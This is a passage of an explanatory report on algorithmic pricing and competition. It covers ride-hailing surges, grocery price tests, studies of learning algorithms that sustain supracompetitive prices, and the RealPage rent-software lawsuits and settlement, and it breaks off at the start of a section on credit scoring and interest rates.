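The simplest model has two drivers. With 1.5 customers on average, a normal fare of $20 and a surge fee of up to $15, the model sets the fare at $25 if one driver switches off and $35 if both do. Each driver can expect to earn $15 if both stay on and about $26 if both switch off and return together. A driver who switches off alone can expect only $12.50, because the other driver takes the first customer. A driver therefore earns more by switching off only if the other does too, which may be why the airport drivers coordinated. With 1.2 customers on average, staying on is better whatever the other driver does. The tactic is also less attractive if customers give up when fares rise.

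Schröder and colleagues then examined fares on 137 routes in 59 urban areas and found similar patterns in several other cities, including Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and Chennai. The researchers could not see how many drivers were online, so the patterns do not prove that drivers caused those surges.

### Price tests on shoppers

Shoppers cannot respond strategically to a price test they do not know about. Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company, bought Eversight in 2022 and offered retailers Eversight's AI software for running price experiments. Instacart claimed that the software could increase a shop's sales by 1 to 3 per cent, and said in its marketing material that shoppers were unaware of the experiments.

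Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a joint study with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, tested what Instacart's customers were charged. In September 2025, volunteers put the same groceries from the same shop into their online baskets at the same time and sent in screenshots. Of the 437 volunteers, 193 supplied usable data. About 74 per cent of the items had more than one price. On average, the highest price for those items was 13 per cent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 per cent.

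| Item | Shop | Prices shown to different shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| A dozen eggs | Safeway, Washington, D.C. | $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69, $4.79 |
| Wheat Thins crackers | Safeway, Seattle | $3.99, $4.31, $4.69, $4.89 |
| Whole basket | Safeway, Seattle | $114.34, $119.85, $123.93 |
| Whole basket | Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43, $84.81, $84.92, $87.91, $90.47 |

The volunteers stopped before paying, so the study recorded the prices Instacart offered but no purchases. It found no meaningful link between prices and shoppers' age, race, sex, income or past use of Instacart. This fits Instacart's statement that it assigned customers to prices at random and used no personal data to set prices.

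Groundwork Collaborative estimated that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, or 7 per cent of a typical grocery bill. Instacart called this "completely wrong". The figure better describes the gap between a family that always gets the expensive basket and one that always gets the cheap one, because under random assignment most families would get some of each. The study also does not show whether the tests raised prices overall, because it did not record what the items cost beforehand. In Seattle, 62 per cent of the volunteers saw the highest price for the crackers, but that may have been the normal price.

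A randomised test is a good way to avoid incomplete learning because it shows demand at several prices at once. But regret counts only the seller's lost revenue, not the extra 90 cents a shopper pays for crackers at $4.89 when someone else is offered them at $3.99.

On 22 December 2025 Instacart ended all tests that showed customers different prices for the same item at the same shop. Retailers can still charge different prices at different branches, though they learn less about demand this way, because the branches also have different customers.

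Electronic shelf labels let physical shops change prices within seconds, and some politicians fear that supermarkets will use them for surge pricing, raising prices at busy times. A study described in UC San Diego's *New Research Debunks Fears of Supermarket Surge Pricing with Electronic Shelf Labels* (2025) found no sign of surge pricing in more than 180 million observations from one unnamed chain, which introduced the labels in October 2022. Newsday reports that temporary price increases affected only 0.005 per cent of the chain's products on a given day. Other chains may behave differently, and a shop can experiment with prices without surge pricing. In Ipsos' *How digital shelf label expansion signals a new era for supermarkets*, the pricing consultant Robert Phillips expects Walmart to use its new labels to change prices more often, though at most daily, and to experiment with sales.

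More evidence may come from the US Federal Trade Commission. James (2026) reports in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that in October 2026 the commission ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they set prices. The order also covers how ride-hailing and delivery companies calculate pay, which the commission says may depend on a driver's phone use or record of accepting earlier offers. The companies have 45 days to respond, and the commission has not accused any of them of breaking the law.

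## Rival sellers with learning algorithms

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon set their prices for a book about flies by formula. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each time both sellers updated, the prices rose by about 27 per cent, and they reached nearly $24 million. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds. If either seller had kept its price fixed, the other's price would have stopped changing after one update.

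Pricing software that learns from sales data can create a similar loop. When two sellers compete, demand for each one's product depends partly on the other's price. If both use such software, each algorithm learns from sales data that the other's prices helped to produce. When one algorithm changes how it sets prices, the other's past data no longer reflect the current market.

Suppose two coffee roasters have no costs, and each sells this many bags a week:

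48 − 9 × (own price) + 6 × (rival's price)

The competitive price is the one at which neither seller can gain by changing its price while the other's stays the same. Here it is $4, and at that price each roaster sells 36 bags and earns $144. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both businesses would charge. Here it is $8, and at that price each roaster sells 24 bags and earns $192. Any price above the competitive price of $4 is called supracompetitive.

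When both roasters charge $8, each has a reason to undercut the other. If only one cuts its price to $5, it sells 51 bags and earns $255, while its rival earns $48. That is $63 more than it would earn at $8, but if the cut leads both to charge $4 for the next two weeks, it loses $48 in each of those weeks. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without agreement or communication because each expects retaliation for a cut. Competition law typically targets only explicit agreements.

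### Programs that learn to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether pricing programs can learn tacit collusion by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. Each cell estimates the total future profit from taking that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. After each round, the program updates the one cell it used:

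new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how far new evidence moves the estimate, and δ sets the weight on profit one round later. The situation was the pair of prices the two sellers had charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 situations and 3,375 cells. The programs first chose prices at random, then gradually shifted to those with the highest estimates. They had no information about demand and were not instructed to collude.

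Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each version of the market and usually stopped a simulation when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. They measured profit on a scale from 0 per cent at the competitive price to 100 per cent at the monopoly price. Average profit was between 70 and 90 per cent across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation. In the version they studied most closely, it was 85 per cent, which would be about $185 a week for each coffee roaster.

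To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The retaliation made the original cut unprofitable more than 95 per cent of the time. After a small cut, both programs briefly set prices below the level of that cut, which suggests that prices were not merely drifting back to their usual level. When the programs gave little weight to future profits or had no record of past prices, their profits were close to the competitive level.

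One objection is that the programs take far too long to learn. With typical settings they needed about 850,000 rounds, or eight years at one round every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise much earlier, and that a firm could train its software in a simulation first. They tested the second idea by pairing trained programs with new partners. The profit measure fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Relearning could still take months of real trading, though other methods learn faster than Q-learning.

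Collusion also survived when the two sellers were not identical. When one seller's costs were only a quarter of the other's, the profit measure was 71 per cent. The measure was 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. Collusion was weakest when a seller entered and left the market at random, which made price cuts profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases.

These tests are weaker evidence about sellers that use different kinds of software, which may find it harder to coordinate. Wang (2023) estimated demand from customer data at a large online retailer and simulated competition there. Against reinforcement-learning programs (the family that includes Q-learning), simple pricing rules earned more than other reinforcement-learning programs did. A market where every seller uses Q-learning may therefore not last, because a seller could gain by switching to a simple rule.

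High prices can also be a sign of poor learning. Calvano and colleagues criticise a 2008 study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak on this ground, because its programs restricted output even more when they had no memory and so could not punish a rival. In their own simulations, Calvano and colleagues compared each program's final strategy with the best possible reply to its rival. Both programs played a best reply in about half of the runs, and on average a program lost only 0.2 per cent by not playing one. Poor learning therefore explains little of the high prices in their market.

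### Price tests that move together

In other cases, a mistake keeps prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) studies sellers whose software ignores rivals. The software tests several prices and treats any effect of the rival's price as random noise.

Suppose each coffee roaster tests $4 and $6 and fits a straight line to its own sales. If the roasters happen to test the same price at the same time, each sells 36 bags at $4 and 30 at $6. The fitted line is 48 − 3p, which makes $8 look like the best price. Customers seem much less sensitive to price than they are, because both roasters raised their prices together.

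If the tests are independent, the rival's price averages $5 whichever price a roaster is testing. The roaster sells an average of 42 bags at $4 and 24 at $6, which gives the line 78 − 9p and a best price of $4.33. If both roasters repeat the process around their new prices, the best price falls to $4.11, then $4.04, approaching the competitive price. Hansen, Misra and Pai's 2020 appendix to *Algorithmic Collusion* derives both results for any straight-line demand of this kind.

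Once both roasters charge $8, each sells the 24 bags it expects. This is incomplete learning, as with the single roaster stuck at $10, but here the price is too high. The mistaken line predicts that a price of $5 would earn only $165, when it would actually earn $255 if the rival stayed at $8.

The tests can become synchronised without any contact between the sellers. Hansen and colleagues gave each seller a popular algorithm known as UCB, which scores each price by its average profit so far plus a bonus for prices it has rarely tried:

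score = average profit + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the current round and n is the number of times the seller has charged that price. The seller always charges the price with the highest score. Suppose there are two prices and demand is not random. After two rounds, each seller has tried each price once. Their records are identical whether they tried the prices in the same order or in opposite orders, so they make the same choice in every later round. They therefore compare the profit when both charge the high price with the profit when both charge the low one. Hansen and colleagues proved that the share of rounds at the low price falls towards zero.

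Random variation in sales breaks this link by giving the two sellers different records. In simulations with 91 possible prices, the competitive price was $0.40 and the monopoly price $0.80.

| Strength of price signal relative to noise | Median price with two sellers | Runs in which their prices ended within a cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.47 | 3% |
| 1 | $0.64 | 25% |
| 2.5 | $0.70 | 54% |
| 10 | $0.75 | 69% |

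The result depends heavily on the algorithm. When each seller instead picked a random price 1 per cent of the time and otherwise charged the price that had earned the most, prices settled at 41 or 42 cents at every noise level. Sellers that randomise their tests independently therefore avoid the problem.

Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would quickly drop algorithms that fall far short of maximising profit. In the least noisy of these simulations, sellers earned about 81 per cent of what they could have earned against the same rival. But to discover this shortfall, a firm would have to realise that its rival affected its profit, and cut its own price while its rival's stayed the same. Comparing its forecasts with its sales would not reveal it.

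Hansen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Amazon prices from 2014 and 2015, comparing the two most prominent sellers of each of 830 products over time. The correlations between the two sellers' prices clustered near 0 and near 1, as in the simulations. Products with the steadiest demand, judged by how regularly new reviews appeared, had higher prices relative to other sellers' prices for the same product. These results only weakly support the researchers' explanation, because they could not see the sellers' costs, sales or software.

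### High prices without mistakes or threats

Regulators might hope to prevent collusion by requiring algorithms that learn well and cannot make threats. One candidate is the no-regret algorithm, which over many rounds earns a seller almost as much per round as the best single fixed price would have earned, whatever its rival does. A stricter kind, called no-swap-regret, also guarantees that the seller could not have earned more by switching from one price to another every time it charged the first. Jason Hartline and two colleagues showed in 2024 that prices become competitive if all sellers use the stricter kind.

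In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues found that this no longer holds if only one seller uses such an algorithm. In their main model, two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to produce, and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Competition should push the price almost to zero. Suppose buyers will pay up to $10, and the second seller ignores its rival and picks a random price between $0 and $10 each round. The learning seller finds that its best price is $5, which wins half the time and earns an average of $2.50 a round. The second seller wins the other half at an average price of $2.50, so it earns an average of $1.25 a round. Buyers pay $3.75 on average.

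The second seller can do better with a different random mix. It can charge $10 about 37 per cent of the time and spread its other prices so that any price p the learner sets between $3.68 and $10 wins the sale with probability 3.68/p. The learner then earns an average of $3.68 a round from every price in that range, and a slight adjustment to the mix leads it to choose a price just under $10. The second seller usually undercuts that price and also earns about $3.68 a round. Buyers pay about $7.36 on average, close to three-quarters of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated the best mix for up to 200 possible prices and found average prices above two-thirds of the monopoly price.

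The second seller cannot threaten the first, because it never reacts to anything. If the first seller uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, neither seller can gain noticeably by switching to any other algorithm, so the high prices do not result from a failure to optimise either. The proof covers any second seller that earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, but for random pricing the proof guarantees an average price of only about 1 per cent of the monopoly price. The much higher figures come from calculations for particular cases.

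Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (October 2025) reports a disagreement about what to do about pricing algorithms. Hartline would ban all but the no-swap-regret kind, and he and his colleagues can test for that property without seeing the code. He does not count the new result as collusion, which he calls "a two-way thing". Aaron Roth, one of the researchers behind the result, points out that a seller may choose a fixed random strategy just because it is "kind of dumb", which has not historically been illegal. Hartline's ban would work in this model, but it would also outlaw simple strategies that many small sellers might use innocently.

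### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations, which must report their prices to a public database. Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it.

The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set prices. They looked at how often the station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather (summarised in Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

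Stations that adopt software may differ from those that do not, for instance because they expect margins to rise. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had the software as an instrument for adoption, because headquarters may help pay for it. The method fails if brands that promoted the software also did something else that raised margins at the same time.

Adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average, but a station with no local competitor gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, as Harrington (2024) also emphasises. Margins in those markets were then almost 40 per cent higher than in similar markets where no station had adopted, for example nearly 14 cents a litre instead of 10. In an earlier working paper by Assad and the same co-authors, the two figures were 9 and 28 per cent.

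Better demand forecasting alone would not easily explain this pattern, since it should also help a station without competitors. Stations in fully automated markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The method partly produces this finding, because it treated a faster response to competitors as one sign that a station had adopted the software. But that would not explain why only the response to price cuts changed.

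The team also found that margins took about a year to start rising after all the stations in a market had adopted the software, which suggests gradual learning. But a station that changes its price ten times a day makes only 3,650 changes in a year, less than a two-hundredth of the number of rounds the Q-learning programs typically needed. If the software learned to collude, it either learned much faster than those programs or was trained beforehand. The researchers could not tell whether competing stations had bought the same software, which might coordinate their prices without any learning between rivals. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software firms or petrol brands.

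### Fast and slow online retailers

Pricing software can raise prices even if it doesn't learn. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) collected frequent price records from online retailers selling allergy drugs. Some retailers could change prices within hours and respond automatically to rivals, while others changed theirs about once a week. The faster retailers charged less for the same products.

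Suppose one of the coffee roasters sets its price every Monday, and the other sees that price and chooses its own best reply within hours. The slow roaster knows that the fast one will respond to any price cut, so it has less to gain from cutting. Its best price is $4.57, and the fast roaster replies with $4.19. Both prices are above the competitive $4, and profits rise from $144 to about $146 for the slow roaster and $158 for the fast one. In Brown and MacKay's more general model, the faster firm also has lower prices and higher profits than the slower one. They show that both firms earn more than they would by setting prices at the same time, so neither has a reason to return to doing so.

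A large seller can exploit rivals' automatic responses if it can predict them. When both roasters charge $4, one that raises its price to $5 earns $165 if the other follows and $135 otherwise. The increase is worthwhile if the chance that the other follows is above 30 per cent.

The US Federal Trade Commission accuses Amazon of using this kind of prediction. In September 2023 the commission and 17 states sued the company, alleging among other things that an algorithm called Nessie identified products whose prices other online shops would raise if Amazon did. According to the commission, Amazon raised those prices, kept them high once the others had followed, and made more than $1 billion in extra profit. Amazon says the commission misrepresents Nessie. It says the tool was meant to stop automatic price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that the company scrapped it years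 ago because it did not work as intended.

The commission relies on its power to stop unfair methods of competition, which can cover one company acting alone, so the allegation does not require the other shops to have agreed to anything. It also does not require Nessie's predictions to have been wrong. In 2024 a federal judge in Seattle allowed the claim to proceed, and the court later scheduled a trial for February 2027.

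## Competitors that use the same pricing software

Many competing American landlords get daily rent recommendations from the same Texas software company, RealPage. When a landlord adopts a recommendation or something close to it and a tenant signs, the lease joins the data behind later recommendations to that landlord and its competitors. RealPage therefore already has data from rivals' leases, whereas the pricing programs in the previous section had to learn about rivals by trial and error.

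A pricing model's errors feed back more strongly when competitors share the model. Suppose ten similar buildings charge $1,500 a month, and the software advises each landlord to keep pace with the market. A mistake in the data then makes the software overstate the market rent by $30. If one landlord uses the software and follows it exactly, the average rent rises by $3. If all ten do, it rises by $30, and the new leases match the mistaken estimate. The feedback gain, which is the fraction of the error that reaches the average rent, equals the share of landlords who use the software times the share of each recommended change that they adopt. If six of the ten adopt three-quarters of each change, the gain is 0.45 and the error shrinks toward zero over successive rounds of leases. Empty apartments also push rents back down.

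Sharing can also distort the software's estimate of how many tenants a building would lose by raising its rent. If the rents in its data rose together, tenants may look less sensitive to price than they are, as customers did to the coffee roasters who ran their price tests at the same time. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) lists such mistakes as one possible cause of high rents. Another is that the designers deliberately built the software to maximise the landlords' combined profit.

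### RealPage's data and recommendations

Much of the public information about RealPage's software comes from a lawsuit by the US government and ten states. Their amended complaint, reprinted in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), quotes many company documents, but no court has tried its allegations.

RealPage has sold three pricing products. YieldStar was the original, and AI Revenue Management (AIRM) succeeded it in 2020. RealPage bought the third, Lease Rent Options (LRO), from a competitor in 2017. By its own estimate, RealPage has at least 80 per cent of the market for such software.

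About 3 million apartments use YieldStar or AIRM, but the two products draw on data from more than 16 million, because RealPage also collects leases through its other software for landlords. The data include renewals, lease lengths, rental applications and rents after discounts. RealPage also called landlords more than 50,000 times a month to ask about rents and occupancy. LRO relied mainly on landlords to enter their competitors' rents, which they found on public websites or by asking.

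AIRM uses the pooled data in three stages. Three or four times a year, RealPage retrains the supply and demand models it uses for all AIRM customers. Every night, AIRM compares each building's leasing with its forecast and recommends a rent for each floor plan. It may recommend an increase just because competitors' rents have gone up, even if the building's own supply and demand are in balance. Finally, it adjusts the rent for each apartment, partly to stop too many leases from expiring at once.

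Some of these rules favour higher rents. According to the complaint, AIRM and YieldStar never recommend less than a minimum calculated from competitors' leases, but they can exceed the corresponding maximum. The adjustment for expiring leases can raise a rent but not lower it. If the software sets rents in a neighbourhood too high, empty apartments should lead it to recommend cuts, but not below a minimum calculated partly from those high rents.

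Landlords do not have to accept the recommendations, though RealPage made it easier to accept than to refuse. A manager could accept many at once but had to give a business reason for each refusal. A RealPage adviser might then dispute it with the manager's boss. An optional setting accepted changes automatically, within default limits of 3 per cent a day and 8 per cent a week.

Between January 2017 and June 2023, landlords set new rents within 1 per cent of the software's recommendation 40 to 50 per cent of the time. Nearly 60 per cent of final prices were within 2.5 per cent of it, and more than 85 per cent were within 5 per cent. The last figure is weak evidence of influence, because a landlord who ignored a recommended 3 per cent increase and left the rent unchanged would also be within 5 per cent.

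RealPage says landlords may follow, change or ignore its recommendations, and that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than a competitor's rents. It says it uses combined, anonymous data to help estimate how sensitive tenants are to price. ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation preceded the lawsuits, quotes a RealPage lawyer as saying that the company believes its use of data has led to "lower rents, less vacancies". It also reports that, according to prosecutors, one landlord raised rents by more than 25 per cent within 11 months of adopting the software. Neither statement shows what rents would have been without the software.

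### Telling better forecasts from coordination

Software can raise rents by helping each landlord notice strong demand sooner, which may make the market work better. It can also raise them by getting landlords to act as if they were one company. Calder-Wang and Kim call the second effect coordination, whether or not anyone agreed to it. They worked out how each effect would change rents and occupancy, the share of apartments with tenants.

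| Comparison | Better response to demand | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in a slump | Users have lower rents and higher occupancy | Users have higher rents and lower occupancy |
| Users and non-users in a boom | Users have higher rents and lower occupancy | Users have higher rents and lower occupancy |
| Users with many or few neighbours on the same software | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | More neighbours on the software means higher rents and lower occupancy |

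They tested these predictions on about 37,000 apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas between 2005 and 2019. They searched old conference surveys, press releases and social media to find out which management companies used pricing software and when they started. By 2019, companies that used the software managed about a third of the apartments in the data.

In 2009, during the recession, users charged almost 4 per cent less than non-users in similar buildings in the same city. In 2015 they charged nearly 3 per cent more and had occupancy about 0.7 percentage points lower. The lower rents in 2009 are good evidence that the software helped landlords respond to demand. The evidence that it also raised occupancy that year is weaker, because the increase in the researchers' preferred analysis was small enough to be due to chance.

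The comparison between neighbourhoods also suggests coordination. Where YieldStar's share of apartments was 10 percentage points higher, its users charged about 0.4 per cent more and had occupancy 0.4 percentage points lower. For LRO, rents were about 0.7 per cent higher and occupancy was 0.6 points lower. Better forecasting alone should not move rents and occupancy in opposite directions, but higher costs in those neighbourhoods could also produce this pattern.

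To deal with this problem, Calder-Wang and Kim used a standard pricing rule:

(rent − cost) / rent = 1 / e

Here cost is what the landlord spends to let one more apartment, and e is the percentage of tenants a building loses when its rent rises by 1 per cent. An estimate based on renters' choices in ten cities puts e at about 3.3 for a single building. Coordinating landlords face a lower e because some tenants who leave one building move to another in the group.

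The researchers could use the rents and their estimate of e to calculate each building's implied costs, first assuming that landlords competed and then assuming that users of the same software coordinated. A building's unexplained costs should not depend on how closely its rivals resemble it, so an assumption is probably wrong if it makes those costs look oddly high wherever a building has many close rivals.

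For the years up to 2017, coordination within each group of users, YieldStar's and LRO's, fitted the data better than competition. The test found no clear coordination between the two groups. For 2018 and 2019, after RealPage bought LRO, the test could not distinguish full coordination among all of RealPage's customers from competition, but partial coordination fitted the data better than no coordination.

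The test picks the better of two models, but both could be wrong. In slides for a conference in February 2026, Calder-Wang and Kim call their results "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". Their data also end before RealPage launched AIRM.

*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) examines another possibility, that pooled data change rents by giving each landlord more information while they all still compete. The method finds which costs could explain the observed rents under any arrangement of shared information. If no plausible costs could explain them, better information alone is not enough to account for the rents.

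### What coordination costs renters

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $25 a month to the average user's rent in 2019, or 1.4 per cent. If all RealPage's customers had coordinated with each other, the figure would have been $53. Across the 4.2 million apartments that use the software, $25 a month comes to about $1.26 billion a year. (The paper gives $1.5 billion, which does not match its own monthly total of $105 million.)

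The effect is small because a landlord who raises the rent loses few tenants to other users of the same software. Of every 100 households that leave a building in the data, about 79 move to rental housing outside the data, such as a smaller building. If the other 21 spread out evenly and each program has 16 per cent of the apartments, three or four move to a building with the same software. Under the pricing rule, keeping those households would justify adding about $28 to a rent of $1,775, which is close to the researchers' estimate.

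The White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) published a much higher figure in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). It estimated that coordination cost renters in buildings with RealPage's software $70 a month, or 4 per cent of rent, and $3.8 billion in total in 2023. CEA assumed that landlords coordinated, citing an earlier draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, and did not test whether they did.

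An appendix by CEA (2024) explains the calculation. That draft put e at 4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for all apartments together. CEA drew a straight line between these values, which gives an e of 4.22 for a program that covers 20 per cent of a city's apartments. If the rent is $1,750, the pricing rule implies that the landlord's cost is $1,335. A landlord with the same cost who set rents independently, with an e of 4.79, would charge $1,687, so coordination costs the renter $63 a month.

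The straight line is probably the main reason CEA's estimate is so high. For a program with 16 per cent of apartments, the line lowers e by almost 10 per cent, as if nearly 10 of every 100 departing households, rather than three or four, moved to another user's building. The result also depends heavily on the values of e. With the 2026 version's values of 3.26 and 1.30, the $63 in the example becomes $106.

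CEA says its total is probably a lower bound, because other landlords may raise their rents when RealPage's customers do. But that holds only if the software causes its users to coordinate. If they compete, or would have coordinated without the software, it adds no cost through coordination.

Critics of the government's case think the small size of the effect is the important result. *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, by Doane, Froeb and colleagues, points out that an increase of about 1.5 per cent is far below the double-digit overcharges typical of cartels. Two of the four authors have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. The paper argues that owners of American apartment buildings, which were 94.3 per cent full in February 2026, have little to gain from coordinating. A nearly full building has room for few of a neighbouring building's tenants, so the neighbour's owner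 would lose few tenants to it even without coordination.

They also argue that better forecasts should lower rents. A landlord who is unsure about future demand may leave an apartment empty, hoping for a tenant who will pay more, and has less reason to wait if the forecast is reliable. But Calder-Wang and Kim found that users had lower occupancy than non-users after the recession, which suggests that filling apartments sooner is not the software's main effect.

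### The settlement with the Justice Department

RealPage agreed to settle with the Justice Department in November 2025. The settlement includes no financial penalty, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025), and RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. The most important terms distinguish between training a model and using it to recommend rents for a particular building, which the Department of Justice (2025) calls "runtime operation". National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists most of the terms.

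| Term | Effect on the feedback |
|---|---|
| With limited exceptions, RealPage may not use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends rents | Stops one landlord's latest leases from directly changing a competitor's recommendation |
| It may train models on nonpublic data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases | Delays the return of recommended rents as training data |
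| Its models may not estimate geographic effects for areas smaller than a state | Stops models from learning that tenants in a particular neighbourhood have few alternatives |
| It must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices | Lets empty apartments push rents down further |
| It must stop surveying landlords for sensitive information | Closes another source of competitors' data |
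| Its meetings about pricing software may not cover pricing strategies or trends drawn from nonpublic data | Limits coordination between people |
| It must accept a court-appointed monitor and help the government's case against landlords | Has no direct effect, but makes violations easier to detect |

The 12-month rule slows the feedback from training but may not weaken it. RealPage used to retrain AIRM every three or four months, so a recommended rent could soon influence the next model. Now that influence will take at least a year, and longer if the lease is still active. Each round of feedback may carry over the same share of an error as before, so an error that would have disappeared in a year could last for several.

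Even a model trained on old data may underestimate how many tenants a building would lose by raising its rent alone, if rents rose together in the period the data covers. None of the terms in the table requires RealPage to correct for this error.

The results for LRO also raise doubt about the settlement's focus on pooled data. LRO relied mainly on information that landlords entered themselves, yet in the neighbourhood comparison Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of coordination at least as strong among its users as among YieldStar's. Either landlords can coordinate through shared software without pooling their lease data, or Calder-Wang and Kim mistook something else for coordination.

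Doane and colleagues fear that the settlement could raise rents. If landlords know how full their competitors are, they can cut rents when a competitor has many empty apartments and raise them when it is full. In the paper's model, competition lowers the average rent when landlords adjust to these conditions. The settlement would prevent RealPage's software from using the current data needed for these adjustments. Data would also be needed to tell whether the benefit is larger than the harm from coordination, and the paper has no such measurements from real apartments.

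The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage needs a court's approval. In May 2026, Learn Laws' *DOJ Stands Firm on RealPage Antitrust Settlement Amidst Public Scrutiny* (2026) reported that the department had answered eight public comments and still intended to seek approval.

### Lawsuits and new laws

American courts disagree about which rule of existing competition law applies to shared pricing software. Under the stricter per se rule, price-fixing between competitors is illegal whether or not it raised prices. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs the effects on competition, so estimates like Calder-Wang and Kim's matter much more.

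A federal court in Tennessee chose the rule of reason for renters' lawsuits against RealPage and its customers. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the court saw coordination between competitors but did not consider it a straightforward price-fixing conspiracy. Landlords had adopted the software at different times, had not communicated directly, and had kept some control over their rents. In a similar case against RealPage's competitor Yardi, a federal judge in Seattle applied the per se rule in 2024.

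Most of the claims against RealPage may never reach a verdict. Doane and colleagues count 26 settlements with renters that a court has preliminarily approved. Washington, D.C., is still suing RealPage and several landlords, but a judge has cancelled the trial date of 29 March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

In another industry, PYMNTS reports in *McDonald’s Lawsuit Joins Widespread Legal Challenges to AI Pricing Algorithms* (2026) that McDonald's has faced a federal antitrust lawsuit over pricing software since October 2026. In the European Union, Article 101 of the founding treaty covers agreements between competitors. The European Commission's September 2026 guidelines concern Article 102, which bans the abuse of a dominant position, so they are more relevant to a dominant software company than to the landlords or shops that use its product.

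California and New York have passed laws aimed at shared pricing software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers software in any industry that uses competitors' data to influence prices. It bans using the software as part of an illegal agreement, and bans pressuring others to adopt the software's recommendations. It also helps lawsuits get past their first stage, because plaintiffs don't have to rule out at the start that the companies acted independently.

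New York's law applies to rents and goes further by restricting landlords' use of the software itself. RealPage challenged it under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A federal judge in Manhattan temporarily blocked enforcement in September 2026, finding RealPage "marginally" likely to win on that claim, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The order covers only part of the law, according to PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026).

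New York's attorney general has asked the judge to reconsider, and Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that RealPage opposes the request. If RealPage eventually wins, states may find it harder to ban software that recommends prices. They could still prosecute competitors who use it to carry out a price-fixing agreement.

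## Credit scores that change who repays

Lenders also use algorithms to set interest rates, and the rate on a loan can affect whether the borrower repays. Unlike a landlord, who loses a tenant by asking too much, a lender that charges too much may still make the loan and then lose the money it lent.

A credit score summarises how likely a borrower is to fall seriously behind on a loan within a fixed period. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, for example, study models of whether an American mortgage goes at least 90 days overdue, or worse, within 24 months. The traditional model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each of the borrower's features, x, by a weight, b, estimated from past loans, and converts the total into a probability of default, p:

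s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A total of −2.2 gives a default probability of 10 per cent, and −1.4 gives about 20 per cent. In commercial scores such as FICO, the best-known American one, a higher number means a safer borrower.

The lender's software then compares the score with a cut-off to approve or reject the application, and uses the score to set the interest rate. The score may also determine the credit limit, which affects how much people borrow. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) found that Mexican cardholders took on about 32 pesos more debt for every 100 pesos added to their limit.

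### Interest rates and default

Borrowers who pay high rates default more often, but this does not show that high rates cause default, because lenders charge high rates to people they already consider risky. In addition, people who know they are riskier than their score suggests may accept an expensive loan that safer people would refuse, which economists call adverse selection.

*Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) separated these explanations through an experiment with a South African lender that typically charged about 200 per cent a year. In 2003 the lender mailed loan offers at randomly chosen rates to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records. Of these, 5,028 applied and 4,348 got a loan. After approving each loan and agreeing its size and length, the lender surprised about 41 per cent of clients with a lower rate than the letter had offered. After the paperwork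 was finished, it also told 47 per cent of clients that they could have the same rate on any further loans for a year if they stayed in good standing.

| Clients compared | What the comparison isolates | Result |
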